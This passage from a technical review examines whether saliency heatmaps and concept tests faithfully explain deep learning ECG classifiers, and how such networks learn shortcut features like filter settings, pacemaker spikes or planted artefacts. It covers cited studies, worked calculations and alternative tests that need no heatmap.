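Most researchers who publish ECG heatmaps compare them with known cardiac signs rather than testing them against the model. If a map highlights the signs a cardiologist would look for, they conclude that the network has learned those signs. This inference is safer for some diagnoses than for others, because maps tend to highlight some parts of the tracing regardless of what the network has learned.

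### What a plausible map would highlight

| Diagnosis | Main signs | What a plausible map would highlight |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation | No P waves; irregular gaps between beats | The stretch before each QRS complex; perhaps the R peaks, as markers of the rhythm |
| First-degree AV block | PR interval over 200 ms | The P wave and the start of the QRS complex, or everything between them |
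| Left bundle branch block | QRS complex of at least 120 ms; mostly downward in V1; broad, notched R wave in I, aVL, V5 and V6; T wave pointing the opposite way to the QRS complex | The whole QRS complex and the T wave in those leads |
| Right bundle branch block | QRS complex over 120 ms; M-shaped in V1 and V2; broad S wave in V5 and V6 | The whole QRS complex in those leads |
| Acute infarction | ST elevation or depression in neighbouring leads | The ST segment in a group of leads facing the same part of the heart |

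Even a map that fits the table can be interpreted in more than one way. Bender, Beinecke and colleagues (2022) point out in *Analysis of a Deep Learning Model for 12-Lead ECG Classification* that the quivering atria in atrial fibrillation produce small fibrillatory waves, which can mimic P waves and are usually clearest in V1. Colour before the QRS complex in V1 could therefore mean that the network responds to the missing P wave or to the fibrillatory waves.

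### Atrial fibrillation and bundle branch block

Bender and colleagues studied a network that another group had trained on more than two million ECGs from a Brazilian telehealth service. They applied integrated gradients, with a flat line as the baseline, to 600 recordings from Chinese hospitals: 200 with atrial fibrillation, 200 with left bundle branch block and 200 normal. They averaged the resulting scores by diagnosis, by lead and by position in the beat. Results were similar on PTB-XL, a German database.

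For both diagnoses, V1 was the lead in which patients and healthy people differed most, which agrees with textbook descriptions. In normal recordings, the P wave had strongly negative scores for atrial fibrillation, meaning that a visible P wave counted as evidence against the diagnosis. This is the most convincing match in the study, because integrated gradients with a flat baseline tends to give larger scores to tall waves, and the P wave is small.

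The maps of healthy people showed that the network used P waves. A doctor looking at the map of one patient with atrial fibrillation would probably not have seen this, because those individual maps usually highlighted R waves and only rarely the place where the P wave was missing, as one would expect with a flat baseline.

Bender and colleagues also report that a recording's average score rose with the network's output, but this follows from the completeness of integrated gradients, which makes the scores add up to the output for the ECG minus the output for the baseline. Each recording had 12 × 4,096 = 49,152 scores, so

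$$\text{average score}=\frac{f(x)-f(x')}{49{,}152}$$

and the average would rise with the output even if the network had learned nothing about the heart.

Other signs were weak or absent. In left bundle branch block, the T wave that points away from the QRS complex had only small positive scores, although upright T waves in normal recordings had clearly negative ones. The typical score in V4 to V6 was close to zero. Bender and colleagues suggest that the network may not have learned the signs in the left-sided leads, but they averaged positive and negative scores together, so strong evidence for and against the block could have cancelled out.

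The irregular rhythm of atrial fibrillation is harder still to find in the maps. The R peaks had the highest scores. Bender and colleagues assume that the network used the spacing of these peaks, because the QRS complex looks much the same with or without atrial fibrillation. They acknowledge that the maps cannot confirm this, and R peaks tend to score highly under this method anyway. One could test the assumption by spacing the beats in each recording evenly without changing their shape. If the predicted probability of atrial fibrillation fell, the network was using the irregularity.

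### Maps of wrong predictions

When a recording contained noise or a drifting baseline, the scores were often concentrated there. In one patient with atrial fibrillation, the network gave a probability of only 0.008, and the map highlighted an artefact in V1. A doctor who saw that map would have good reason to distrust the result. But the map also highlighted an artefact in V1 in another patient, for whom the network correctly gave a probability of about 0.90. A highlighted artefact is therefore a reason to repeat the recording, but it doesn't prove that the network made a mistake.

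Pantelidis, Mystakidi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond black-box electrocardiogram analysis*, studied errors in diagnosing fast heart rhythms. They retrained an existing network on about 1,000 ECGs for each of five rhythms and made Grad-CAM maps for leads II and V1. The maps highlighted flutter waves, the regular atrial waves that identify atrial flutter, although the network detected only 54% of flutter cases.

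In other cases, the maps pointed to possible causes of error. The network mistook the wide QRS complexes produced by pacemakers for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerous rhythm from the lower chambers. It also overdiagnosed flutter in noisy recordings, apparently because it took the noise for extra P waves. That explanation is a guess about how the network used the highlighted segment. Filtering out the noise and rerunning the network would be a simple test.

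### Averages over many patients

A researcher can nearly always find a few saliency maps that match known cardiac physiology. To avoid hand-picking examples, Wagner and colleagues averaged the maps for the 100 ECGs in PTB-XL with the highest predicted probability of each diagnosis. They did this for a small network and a larger one.

For a thickened left ventricle, both networks' maps highlighted the R peaks in V5, V1 and V6 most strongly. The R wave in V5 is one of the two terms in the Sokolow-Lyon index, but the other, the S wave in V1, did not stand out. For old anterior infarctions, the maps highlighted the start of the QRS complex in V1 and V2. For old inferior infarctions, they highlighted the Q wave in II, III and aVF, as expected, but also in aVL, which faces a different part of the heart. The aVL result is less surprising given that aVL equals (I − III)/2, so a Q wave in lead III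 also changes aVL.

The maps for left bundle branch block matched cardiac physiology less well. For both networks, they highlighted mainly V1, but the highlighted parts included the second half of the P wave and the flat segment after it, neither of which is a sign of the block. Wagner and colleagues speculate that the networks were responding to the smoother start of the QRS complex. The maps were also averaged over the ECGs on which the networks were most confident, so they provide little information about borderline cases.

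### Testing for a named feature

To find out whether the networks used QRS width, Wagner and colleagues turned to a method called testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The tester collects ECGs that have a feature, such as a QRS complex wider than 120 ms, and random ECGs that don't. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two groups by their activations *h* in one of the network's hidden layers. This gives a direction *v* in which the activations move when the feature is present. For each ECG with the diagnosis, the tester then calculates

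$$D=\nabla_h s\cdot v$$

which is positive if a small step in that direction would raise the score *s* for the diagnosis. The TCAV score is the share of ECGs for which *D* is positive. A score near 1 means that the feature counts towards the diagnosis, near 0 that it counts against it, and near 0.5 that it has no consistent effect.

Wagner and colleagues repeated this with ten trained copies of each network and ten concept vectors per copy. They accepted a result only if the classifier was more than 70% accurate and the scores were consistently above or consistently below 0.5. In both networks, wide QRS complexes counted towards left bundle branch block, a high Sokolow-Lyon index towards a thickened left ventricle, and abnormal Q waves towards infarction. Wide QRS complexes and abnormal Q waves also counted against a normal ECG. A high Sokolow-Lyon index did not consistently count against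 one, which makes sense because many healthy people meet that criterion.

These results are more informative than a heatmap because they identify a specific feature, which can be a width or an interval. But features tend to occur together. Many ECGs with a wide QRS complex also have a T wave pointing the opposite way, so the direction *v* may partly represent the T wave. Comparison ECGs with similar T waves but a normal QRS width would help to separate the two. A network can also evidently learn the make-up of its training data as well as physiology. In the same analysis, female sex counted towards a normal ECG, which Wagner and colleagues attribute at least partly to normal ECGs being more common among the women in the database.

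### Why a highlighted QRS complex is weak evidence

*Beyond Local Inspection* measured how well maps from 13 attribution methods matched clinical guidelines. Its researchers trained one network for each of four diagnoses on PTB-XL and, with cardiologists' help, marked the part of the beat that matters for each. They then calculated coverage, the share of a map's positive score that fell in the marked part, and rescaled it so that 0% is what a random map achieves and 100% is perfect:

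$$\text{normalised coverage}=\frac{c-r}{1-r}$$

where *c* is the coverage of the map and *r* that of a random map. They also scored the height of the tracing itself as if it were a heatmap. The results for that and four of the methods were:

| Map | AV block | Ischaemia | Right bundle branch block | Left bundle branch block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of the tracing | −33% | −5% | 42% | 22% |
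| Integrated gradients | −9% | −15% | 94% | 72% |
| LRP | 25% | −54% | 96% | 91% |
| Plain gradient | 45% | −9% | 53% | 55% |
| LRP with SIGN | 57% | 42% | 81% | 64% |

The height of the tracing contains no information about the network, yet it matched the marked part better than chance for both bundle branch blocks, because that part was the tall QRS complex. In ischaemia, a shortage of blood to the heart muscle, the marked part was the ST segment, which is low and lies between two taller waves. Nine of the 13 methods did worse than chance on at least one diagnosis, and ischaemia was the hardest diagnosis for almost all the methods.

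A highlighted segment is stronger evidence that a network uses that segment if the map would rarely highlight it otherwise. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the odds are even that a network uses the QRS complex, and that a map highlights it 95% of the time if the network uses it and 80% of the time if not. Seeing it highlighted raises the probability that the network uses it only from 50% to 54%. If the odds are also even for the P wave, but a map highlights it 60% of the time when the network uses it and 10% of the time when it doesn't, seeing it highlighted raises the probability from 50% to 86%. This is another reason to give more weight to Bender and colleagues' P-wave result than to the highlighted QRS complexes in bundle branch block.

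The SIGN variants were the only family of methods that beat chance throughout. In its simplest form, SIGN multiplies the gradient by the sign of the voltage instead of the voltage itself, so a wave's height does not by itself raise its score. *Beyond Local Inspection* calls such variants a more suitable choice for clinical use, but its evidence is not enough to support this because, as it acknowledges, the study measured plausibility and not faithfulness.

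A map with low coverage may still be faithful to the network. Gradient × input gives a low-amplitude ST segment a small score even if the network is as sensitive to it as to the R wave. A network may also detect ischaemia partly from the T wave, which lay outside the marked region.

Processing attribution scores after they are computed can also improve the match. *Validating the Clinical Utility of CineECG 3D Reconstructions through Cross-Modal Feature Attribution* reports that attributions from a twelve-lead model agreed better with experts' markings after being averaged over the leads and projected onto a three-dimensional path through the heart. This may well make the attributions easier to read, but the network did not change, so the better agreement is not new evidence about how it makes its predictions.

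Without marked regions, the standard for clinical relevance can be so loose that almost any map meets it. Krishna, Lang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the black box*, trained a network to detect ischaemia in emergency patients with chest pain and applied Grad-CAM, saliency and SmoothGrad × SIGN. They report that all three methods highlighted clinically relevant regions, but different ones in the same ECG. That three different maps can all meet the standard suggests it is a weak test.

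### Six levels of explanation

The scale on which Arends and colleagues put heatmaps at level 1 has six levels:

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | "Atrial fibrillation: 97%" |
| 1 | Localisation | A heatmap over the P-wave region in V1 |
| 2 | Feature modulation | Shortening the PR interval makes the model more confident of a normal rhythm |
| 3 | Named features | ST elevation in V2 |
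| 4 | Causal reasoning | Inferior ST elevation with reciprocal changes suggests an infarction |
| 5 | Expert-level explanation | An account that combines the ECG with the patient's history and the medical literature |

The step from level 1 to level 4 is large because the meaning of many signs depends on other signs. ST elevation in V2 and V3 is not abnormal in itself, as Arends and colleagues point out, but it suggests ischaemia if there are also Q waves or reciprocal changes (opposite changes in leads that face the other side of the heart). A heatmap that coloured both the elevation and the reciprocal changes would look the same whether the network required both signs together or added the evidence from each, although the two networks would treat a patient with only one sign differently.

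The scale measures how informative an explanation is, not whether it is true. A language model given only the network's output, "infarction", could write a fluent level 5 explanation. Explanations at higher levels therefore need tests of faithfulness at least as much as heatmaps do. Arends and colleagues expect counterfactual ECGs and networks based on example ECGs to reach levels 2 and 3.

### When there is no textbook sign

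If a network predicts something that cardiologists can't see on an ECG, an unexpected map may reflect a new sign, something in the data that has little to do with the heart, or a failure of the attribution method. Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues (2021) make one of the best-known claims of such a discovery in *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*. They trained networks on ECGs from 8,939 Danish adults, tested them on another 6,667, and explained the predictions with ECGradCAM, a version of Grad-CAM averaged over the leads.

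Hicks and colleagues began with measurements for which they knew what the maps should highlight. For the QT interval, the maps highlighted the start of the QRS complex and the end of the T wave. For the PR interval, they also highlighted the T wave, which isn't part of that interval. This highlighting was a poor guide to the T wave's importance, since replacing the T wave with a straight line raised the average error for the PR interval only from 2.7 to 3.8 ms, whereas removing the P wave raised it to 33 ms.

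Without a P wave, the network's error was 33 ms, much worse than the 17.6 ms error from guessing the average PR interval for everyone. The network had therefore lost information and was also giving misleading answers for an ECG unlike any it had seen in training.

Another network predicted a person's sex with 89% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.96. Hicks and colleagues describe this task as nearly impossible for a cardiologist. The maps highlighted the QRS complex, especially the downslope of the R wave. Removing the QRS complex cut accuracy to 62%, removing the T wave cut it to 80%, and removing the P wave made almost no difference. A simple statistical model using QRS duration and the heights and timing of the R and S waves had an AUROC of 0.80, compared with 0.72 for QRS duration alone.

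These results make it likely that the QRS complex matters, but the evidence for the downslope is weaker. The simple model's inputs didn't include the slope itself, and the improvement could have come from the heights of the waves. The map doesn't resolve this, because a narrow patch of colour on the downslope could reflect information from elsewhere in the beat. The network has 16 successive layers with filters 50 samples wide, so each position in the last layer can depend on at least 16 × 49 + 1 = 785 samples, more than the 600 in the whole median beat.

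Researchers could test whether the network uses the downslope by making it slightly steeper or shallower in many ECGs, keeping the wave heights and QRS duration the same, and seeing whether the predicted sex changes. They could test whether the slope really differs between men and women by measuring it with ordinary software in ECGs from another country, recorded on other machines, and checking whether it adds anything to the known differences. If it passed both tests, they would still have to find out whether the difference comes from the heart muscle or from something like body size or electrode position.

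Hicks and colleagues' heart rate network shows why highlighted segments should be checked against physiology. Given only a median beat, it estimated the heart rate to within 1.6 beats per minute on average, without the gaps between beats that a clinician would use. It could have used the QT interval, which shortens as the heart speeds up. But the median beat is 1.2 seconds long, longer than a full cardiac cycle at any rate above 50 beats per minute. Unless the software removes them, parts of the neighbouring beats may be visible at the edges, and the network could infer the rate from their position.

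Age is a harder case, because ageing affects the whole ECG. Hempel, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI associates ECG aging effects with increased cardiovascular risk*, applied a network trained on 1.56 million Brazilian patients to a long-running German population study. Among people aged 40 to 75, those whose predicted age was more than eight years above their real age died at 1.41 times the rate of those with an accurate prediction, after adjustment for age and sex. The original study of the network, *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, found that the age gap predicted deaths even among people with apparently normal ECGs, so the network detects something about health that a routine reading can miss.

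Hempel and colleagues studied a model that predicts age from ECGs, averaging its integrated gradients maps over everyone in the study. In V1, the P wave raised the predicted age, the 30 ms on either side of the R peak lowered it, and the next 60 ms raised it again. In V4, the R peak and the T wave raised it. They conclude that the model focuses on features known to reflect ageing. But they also found that all parts of the waveform had some influence, so the maps were almost bound to include those features.

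A map averaged over everyone also doesn't show why one person's heart looks older than another's. If the baseline was a flat line, as in Bender and colleagues' study, the scores explain the difference between a person's predicted age and the age the network predicts for a flat line. A P wave that added three years to everybody's predicted age would stand out on the average map but would not help distinguish an old heart from a young one. Subtracting the average map of people who looked young for their age from that of people who looked old for theirs would be more informative.

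Hempel and colleagues compared those groups on standard measurements. P wave duration, PR interval, QRS duration and corrected QT interval all differed significantly, but the groups overlapped too much to be told apart by these measurements. The researchers infer that the network combines many small effects, but it could also be using a single feature that nobody measured. Predicting the network's output from a long list of ordinary ECG measurements would show how much of that output remains unexplained.

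An unexpected pattern can also expose errors in the labels. Wagner and colleagues grouped ECGs labelled as anteroseptal infarction (damage to the front wall and the septum between the ventricles) by the similarity of their saliency maps. In one group, the R peaks in V1 to V3 had disappeared, as they do when a scar extends through the full thickness of the wall. In the other, small R peaks remained. For the smaller network, 69% of this second group were women, compared with 53% of all patients with the label. The network gave the group an average probability of 0.27 for anterior infarction and 0.41 for a normal ECG. Wagner and colleagues examined ten of the women's ECGs in detail and concluded that modern standards would class them as normal variants. The saliency maps helped identify which ECGs to recheck, but only rereading the ECGs showed that the labels were doubtful, and ten recordings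 are too few to estimate how many other labels are wrong.

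## Shortcut features and whether heatmaps reveal them

A network can do well in testing by using a signal that is not part of the disease, such as the filter setting of one hospital's ECG machines. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls a correlation spurious if it links the label to a feature irrelevant to the intended task. The correlation becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it. Developers often make heatmaps partly to look for shortcuts, and heatmaps do reveal some. But many of the most likely shortcuts in ECG data alter the shape of ordinary waves, so the heatmap of a network that used one would look reasonable.

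### How a network comes to use a shortcut

Training rewards a network for matching the labels, no matter how it does so. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of ECGs from two hospitals that use different machines. At hospital A, 40% of the patients have the disease, and at hospital B, 5% do. If a network recognised only the machine, and gave every ECG from A the same high score and every ECG from B the same low score, it would have an AUROC of 0.75.

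A network that also reads the heartbeat does best on these data by combining the two kinds of evidence:

odds of disease = odds at that hospital × likelihood ratio of the waveform

The likelihood ratio is how many times more common the waveform is in patients with the disease than in patients without it. The odds of disease are 0.40/0.60 = 0.67 at hospital A and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 at hospital B, a ratio of 12.7. A waveform that gets a probability of 10% at B therefore gets 58% at A. This adjustment is statistically sound for these two hospitals, but it is a serious error at a third hospital with the same machines as A.

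These figures are invented, but real data can be just as lopsided. In *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography*, Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues (2023) used 120,112 American examinations, 2.9% of which showed cancer, and 16,693 British ones, 33.9% of which did. In the pooled data, a model that could only tell the two countries apart would detect cancer with an AUROC of 0.77.

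According to the survey, networks tend to learn a shortcut instead of the real signs when the shortcut is simpler or less noisy. *70,075 12-lead ECGs from four Danish cohorts and the UK Biobank* reports a similar finding for ECGs, that pooling cohorts causes bias when the outcome is hard to predict and unevenly distributed between them. Shortcuts are therefore a particular danger for models that predict things no cardiologist can see on an ECG, and nobody can check those models' heatmaps against a textbook.

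### Candidates in ECG data

The survey distinguishes between correlations created by how the data were collected and those that exist in the world. Correlations with recording equipment belong to the first group. In the Danish and British data, a convolutional network could identify which cohort an ECG came from with high accuracy. *Electrocardiogram-based mortality prediction in patients with COVID-19 using machine learning* warns that its hospitals used different machines and filter settings, and the researchers normalised each hospital's data to reduce the effect. Rescaling voltages would not be enough, because it can't restore what a filter has removed.

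Even data from one hospital can contain a shortcut if patients and controls have their ECGs recorded in different places. Brisk, Bond and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of confounding data features*, trained a network on STAFF III, a database of ECGs from patients in whom doctors briefly blocked a coronary artery with a balloon. It had to recognise ECGs taken after 60 seconds of occlusion. At first, the ECGs without occlusion came from a restroom, before the patients entered the operating theatre. The two classes therefore differed in both occlusion and room, and perhaps in posture and electrical interference. A fairer comparison would use non-occlusion ECGs taken in the theatre just before the balloon inflated.

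Misplaced electrodes and implanted devices also affect the tracing. In *Reliable Deep Learning–Based Detection of Misplaced Chest Electrodes During Electrocardiogram Recording*, Rjoob, Bond and colleagues (2021) developed a network to find misplaced electrodes. If staff in a busy emergency department misplace electrodes more often, another network could use the error as a sign of an emergency. Pacemakers produce narrow spikes on the tracing, and people have pacemakers because of heart disease. In *Influence of Pacemaker Artifacts on Deep Neural Networks for ECG Classification*, Graf, Hempel and colleagues (2025) compared a network's performance in patients with and without pacemakers, a question they say has received little attention.

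Drug treatment can also be a shortcut, though a subtler one. Some patients with atrial fibrillation take digoxin, which makes the ST segment sag. A network meant to predict atrial fibrillation from ECGs recorded in normal rhythm might partly detect digoxin, and so identify patients whose doctors already know about the arrhythmia.

Age and sex belong to the second group, because older people really do have more heart disease. Networks can estimate both from the ECG, so a model for almost any disease of old age can improve its score by estimating age. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on how the model is used, but a doctor who knows the patient's age gains nothing from a model that only estimates it. Heart rate can mislead in a similar way. *A Review of the Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Electrophysiology* notes that a network may learn heart rate instead of the arrhythmia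 if most of the atrial fibrillation ECGs in the training data share the same rate.

A network trained on labels from older ECG software may learn the program's criteria, such as its cut-off for the Sokolow-Lyon index, along with its mistakes. Wagner and colleagues trained networks to measure wave heights using values from a commercial University of Glasgow program, so measurements that closely match those values may still differ from the true heights.

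### An artefact inserted on purpose

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) planted a shortcut in ECG data so that they would know which shortcut to look for. They used the PTB-XL dataset, which has 21,837 recordings and 23 diagnoses. In half of the recordings labelled with a thickened left ventricle, they inserted a constant high value into the first second of lead II.

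On clean ECGs, the network had an accuracy of 96% and almost never reported a thickened ventricle in a patient without one. When Pahde and colleagues inserted the artefact into every test ECG, the network made this error in 43% of such patients. Overall accuracy fell only to 94%, presumably because it is an average over 23 diagnoses, so an extra error rate of 43% in one of them can lower it by at most 43/23 = 1.9 percentage points. A developer who checked only overall accuracy would have had little warning of the problem, even on the altered recordings.

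Their procedure, Reveal2Revise, starts by searching for unusual behaviour. For ECGs with the affected diagnosis, they ran LRP from the output back to the last convolutional layer, which gave each ECG one relevance score per channel. SpRAy, a clustering method, grouped the altered ECGs together but did not show them as outliers, probably because they made up half of the class. Comparing channels instead of ECGs did produce an outlying group, and those channels responded to the artefact. Another method, PCX, summarises a diagnosis as a few typical patterns of relevance. One pattern covered 50% of the test ECGs and relied on the same channels. None of these methods can distinguish a shortcut from a rare but valid sign, so a person has to look at the ECGs and decide.

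The next step is to represent the artefact as a direction *h* in the network's activations *a*(x), found in the same way as in TCAV from ECGs with and without it. Every other ECG then gets a score,

$$s_{\text{bias}}(x)=h\cdot a(x)$$

and a person inspects the highest-scoring ones, corrects their labels and fits the direction again. This saves the work of searching thousands of recordings by eye.

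Pahde and colleagues then tried several corrections and repeated the test with the artefact. RRR retrains the network with a penalty on input gradients in the artefact's region. RR-ClArC also retrains the network, but penalises sensitivity along *h*. P-ClArC needs no training and removes the activity along *h* whenever the network makes a prediction. Accuracy on clean ECGs stayed at 96% with all three.

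| Correction | False positives with the artefact inserted | Share of relevance in the first second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 48% |
| RRR | 32% | 57% |
| RR-ClArC | 9% | 26% |
| P-ClArC | 2% | 28% |

With RRR, false positives fell by a quarter, so the network had become less dependent on the artefact, but the share of relevance in the first second rose. A developer who judged RRR by the heatmaps would have concluded that it had made the problem worse. P-ClArC left more relevance in the first second than RR-ClArC but resulted in fewer false positives. The false positive rate is the better test of a correction because it directly measures the harm the artefact does.

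This is good evidence that explanations can help find and remove a shortcut in an ECG network, but the test was easy. A full second at a constant high voltage is obvious to anyone who looks at lead II, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They studied several naturally occurring artefacts in medical images, such as rulers beside skin lesions, but none in ECGs.

### Which shortcuts a heatmap can show

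A heatmap works best as a warning when the shortcut appears in a part of the recording separate from the heartbeat. The table gives the likely result for each candidate shortcut, assuming the heatmap is faithful.

| Shortcut | Where the colour would probably fall | A test that needs no heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Artefact at a fixed time in one lead | On the artefact | Insert it into other ECGs |
| Pacing spikes | On the spikes | Remove the spikes |
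| Muscle noise or electrical interference | Scattered over the recording | Add the same noise to clean ECGs |
| Filter setting | On the QRS complex or ST segment | Apply the other hospital's filter |
| Misplaced chest electrodes | On the R and S waves in the chest leads | Record the same patient with the electrodes in both positions |
| Drug effect | On the ST segment or T wave | Test patients who don't take the drug |
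| Age or sex | On the P wave, QRS complex or T wave | Compare patients of the same age and sex |
| Criteria of older software | On the waves that the criteria use | Compare with echocardiograms or expert readings |

A filter is an example of a hidden shortcut. A simple low-pass filter with a cut-off frequency *f*c reduces a component of frequency *f* to a fraction 1/√(1 + (f/fc)²) of its original height. Changing the cut-off from 150 to 40 hertz hardly affects a slow T wave, because a component at 5 hertz keeps more than 99% of its height either way. But a fine notch in the QRS complex, at about 80 hertz, drops from 88% of its original height to 45%. A network that detected the filter would therefore rely mainly on the QRS complex, and if its task was to detect bundle branch block, a cardiologist would approve of the heatmap. Filters that remove slow drift can distort the ST segment, so a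 model for infarction that relied on this distortion could produce an equally convincing map.

Age is an even harder shortcut to spot because it affects the whole beat. A map could correctly highlight the P wave in V1 without showing whether the network used it to detect disease or to estimate the patient's age.

Some researchers nevertheless treat a sensible map as evidence that a network has no shortcuts. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram to distinguish cavotricuspid isthmus dependence* describes a network that predicts whether a fast atrial rhythm depends on a particular strip of tissue in the right atrium. Its saliency maps highlighted atrial activity rather than the QRS complex, and the paper cites this as a reason for greater confidence in clinical use. The maps are evidence against a shortcut in the QRS complex, but they can't rule out one in the atrial waves, such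 as the effect of a drug that slows the atrial rhythm.

All the data in that study came from one recording system at one centre, which rules out differences between hospitals but not changes over time. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, a study of another medical technology, points out that sensor wear, maintenance and software updates can change the recordings a single device makes. If researchers recruit the patients first and the controls later, a network can use those changes to tell the two groups apart.

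Averaging can also hide a shortcut that a single map would show. The artefact in Pahde and colleagues' study always occurred in the first second of the recording, not at a fixed point in the heartbeat. An average aligned on the R peaks would spread the artefact's score over the whole beat and dilute it with the scores of later beats. Developers should therefore also average the scores by time since the start of the recording.

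### When nobody knows what to look for

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They planted a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of hand radiographs, knee radiographs or dog photographs. To confirm that a network relied on the planted signal, they added it to images that the network had assigned to other classes. They classified a network as reliant if this moved more than 85% of the images to the class linked with the signal, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10% for every signal and class.

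They then compared heatmaps using a measure of visual similarity. Two random images score close to 0 on this measure, and values above 0.75 mean high similarity. For radiographs of hands with a tag, the maps from the reliant network scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that coloured only the tag. But the maps from the normal network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61. A coloured tag was therefore weak evidence that the network used it. Pacing spikes may well cause the same false alarm on ECGs, since several attribution methods tend to highlight tall, steep deflections regardless of what the network has learned.

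Images without the tag contained nothing suspicious to highlight. The two networks' maps still differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four attribution methods. However, a user normally has only one network and so can't make this comparison, and two sound networks can also produce quite different maps. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, the most similar of the three signals to an ECG filter.

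Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings of the classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| Explanation | Not told about possible shortcuts | Told about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
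| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

The explanations made people more doubtful, but only those who had TCAV and knew there might be a shortcut rejected the classifier. TCAV requires the user to name the feature to test, so it cannot help find a shortcut that nobody has thought of. The participants were not clinicians judging individual patients, and Adebayo and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to time series such as ECGs.

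Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations often contain the relevant information in a form people can't see. They used images of simple shapes and three kinds of artefact. For each artefact, they trained 100 networks with it planted as a shortcut and 100 without. A classifier then predicted from a heatmap whether the network being explained used the shortcut. On networks it had not seen before, it was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole image, compared with 50% for guessing.

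The result for noise is encouraging, because noise has no location that a viewer could notice. But the classifier had learned from networks that Cardozo and colleagues deliberately trained to use the same artefact. An ECG developer who suspects that a model relies on a filter could use this method, though it would be simpler to change the filter and see whether the predictions change.

### Tests that need no heatmap

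Validation at another hospital is the most familiar of these tests. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) notes that testing a model on data without the shortcuts sometimes reveals them. The test misses a shortcut present at both hospitals, such as the use of portable machines for the sickest patients. A fall in accuracy can also have causes other than shortcuts, such as milder disease at the second hospital.

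Comparing like with like is more specific. In the invented example of two hospitals, the network that recognised only the machine had an AUROC of 0.75 on the pooled data, but it would have 0.5 within each hospital. Tsue and colleagues separate cases that follow the suspected correlation from cases that go against it. In the example, a network that relied on the machine would do well on sick patients from A and healthy patients from B, and badly on the other patients. To test whether a network relies on age and sex, a developer can match each patient with a healthy person of the same age and sex, and check whether the network does better than a simple model given only those two facts.

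Another test is to train a second network to predict the suspected confounder from the ECG, as with the Danish and British cohorts. If it succeeds, the ECG contains information about the confounder, but the diagnostic network may not use it. If it fails, and is as capable as the diagnostic network, this suggests that the diagnostic network isn't using the confounder either.

The most direct test for a shortcut is to alter the suspected feature. *A Wearable ECG Device for Differentiating Hypertrophic Cardiomyopathy* (2026) had a severe version of the problem because its recordings of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, came from digitised paper, while the comparison recordings came from PhysioNet, a digital archive. To imitate digitisation, the study reduced the PhysioNet recordings to 256 voltage levels, halved their sampling rate and then restored it, added noise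 and drift, and cut them to 2.5 seconds. This is sensible, but it reproduces only the effects of digitisation that the researchers thought of. Printing the PhysioNet recordings and digitising them in the same way as the others would be more convincing.

If a test does find a shortcut, the simplest remedy is usually to rebalance the training data. Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared remedies on tasks that included detecting fluid around the lungs when the diagnosis was correlated with the patient's sex. Rebalancing repeats the rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis until the correlation weakens. Disentanglement divides the network's internal representation into a part *z*₁ for the disease and a part *z*₂ for the confounder, and training minimises

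$$L=L_{\text{classification}}+\lambda\,D(z_1,z_2)$$

where *D* measures the statistical dependence between the two parts and λ sets how heavily it counts. The best models in the comparison used both remedies.

Removing a shortcut can also remove real information. In one of Pahde and colleagues' networks for skin lesions, using P-ClArC to remove a shortcut cut accuracy on clean images from 85% to 42%. Their ECG artefact was unrelated to the heartbeat, so removing it caused no such drop. Age would be much harder to remove, because ageing and disease affect many of the same waves.

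### What heatmaps offer a developer

The direct tests can find a shortcut only if someone already suspects the right feature. A developer can think of filters and pacemakers, but perhaps not of a faulty cable in one clinic that distorts the start of every recording. A heatmap can reveal a feature that nobody suspected, as heatmaps did with the markers on chest radiographs of covid-19 patients.

Developers can also make better use of an imperfect map than clinicians can, because they can examine thousands of ECGs, compare hospitals and try several attribution methods. If a highlighted spike turns out to be a false alarm, they lose only the time it takes to remove the spikes and rerun the network, and no patient is harmed. Wagner and colleagues propose using averaged maps and concept tests in this way, to complement other checks during a model's certification.

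The maps should cover the recordings where a shortcut is most likely to appear. Adebayo and colleagues advise that confirming a visible shortcut requires inputs that contain it and maps for the class associated with it. For an ECG model, that means including noisy, paced and badly recorded ECGs instead of choosing clean examples for a figure. Clustering relevance scores inside the network, as Pahde and colleagues did, is also worth trying. They artificially brightened some chest radiographs, which gave a heatmap no specific location to mark, and clustering still separated the affected images. Researchers could try the same with ECG filters.

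A much simpler audit, a plot of average relevance against time, would have been enough to show the developer where to look for the artefact in lead II. The first second of the recording received 48% of the relevance, compared with the 10% expected from an even spread if the network took all ten seconds as input.

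## Networks built to be interpretable

Heatmaps are post hoc explanations, meaning developers train a network and then look for a way to explain it. In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued against relying on such explanations for high-stakes decisions in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models*. An explanation that matched a model in every case would amount to the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with a network for 90% of patients, it misdescribes the network for the other 10%, and a doctor can't tell which group her patient is in. Rudin recommended interpretable-by-design models, in which a person can inspect the parts that produce the prediction.

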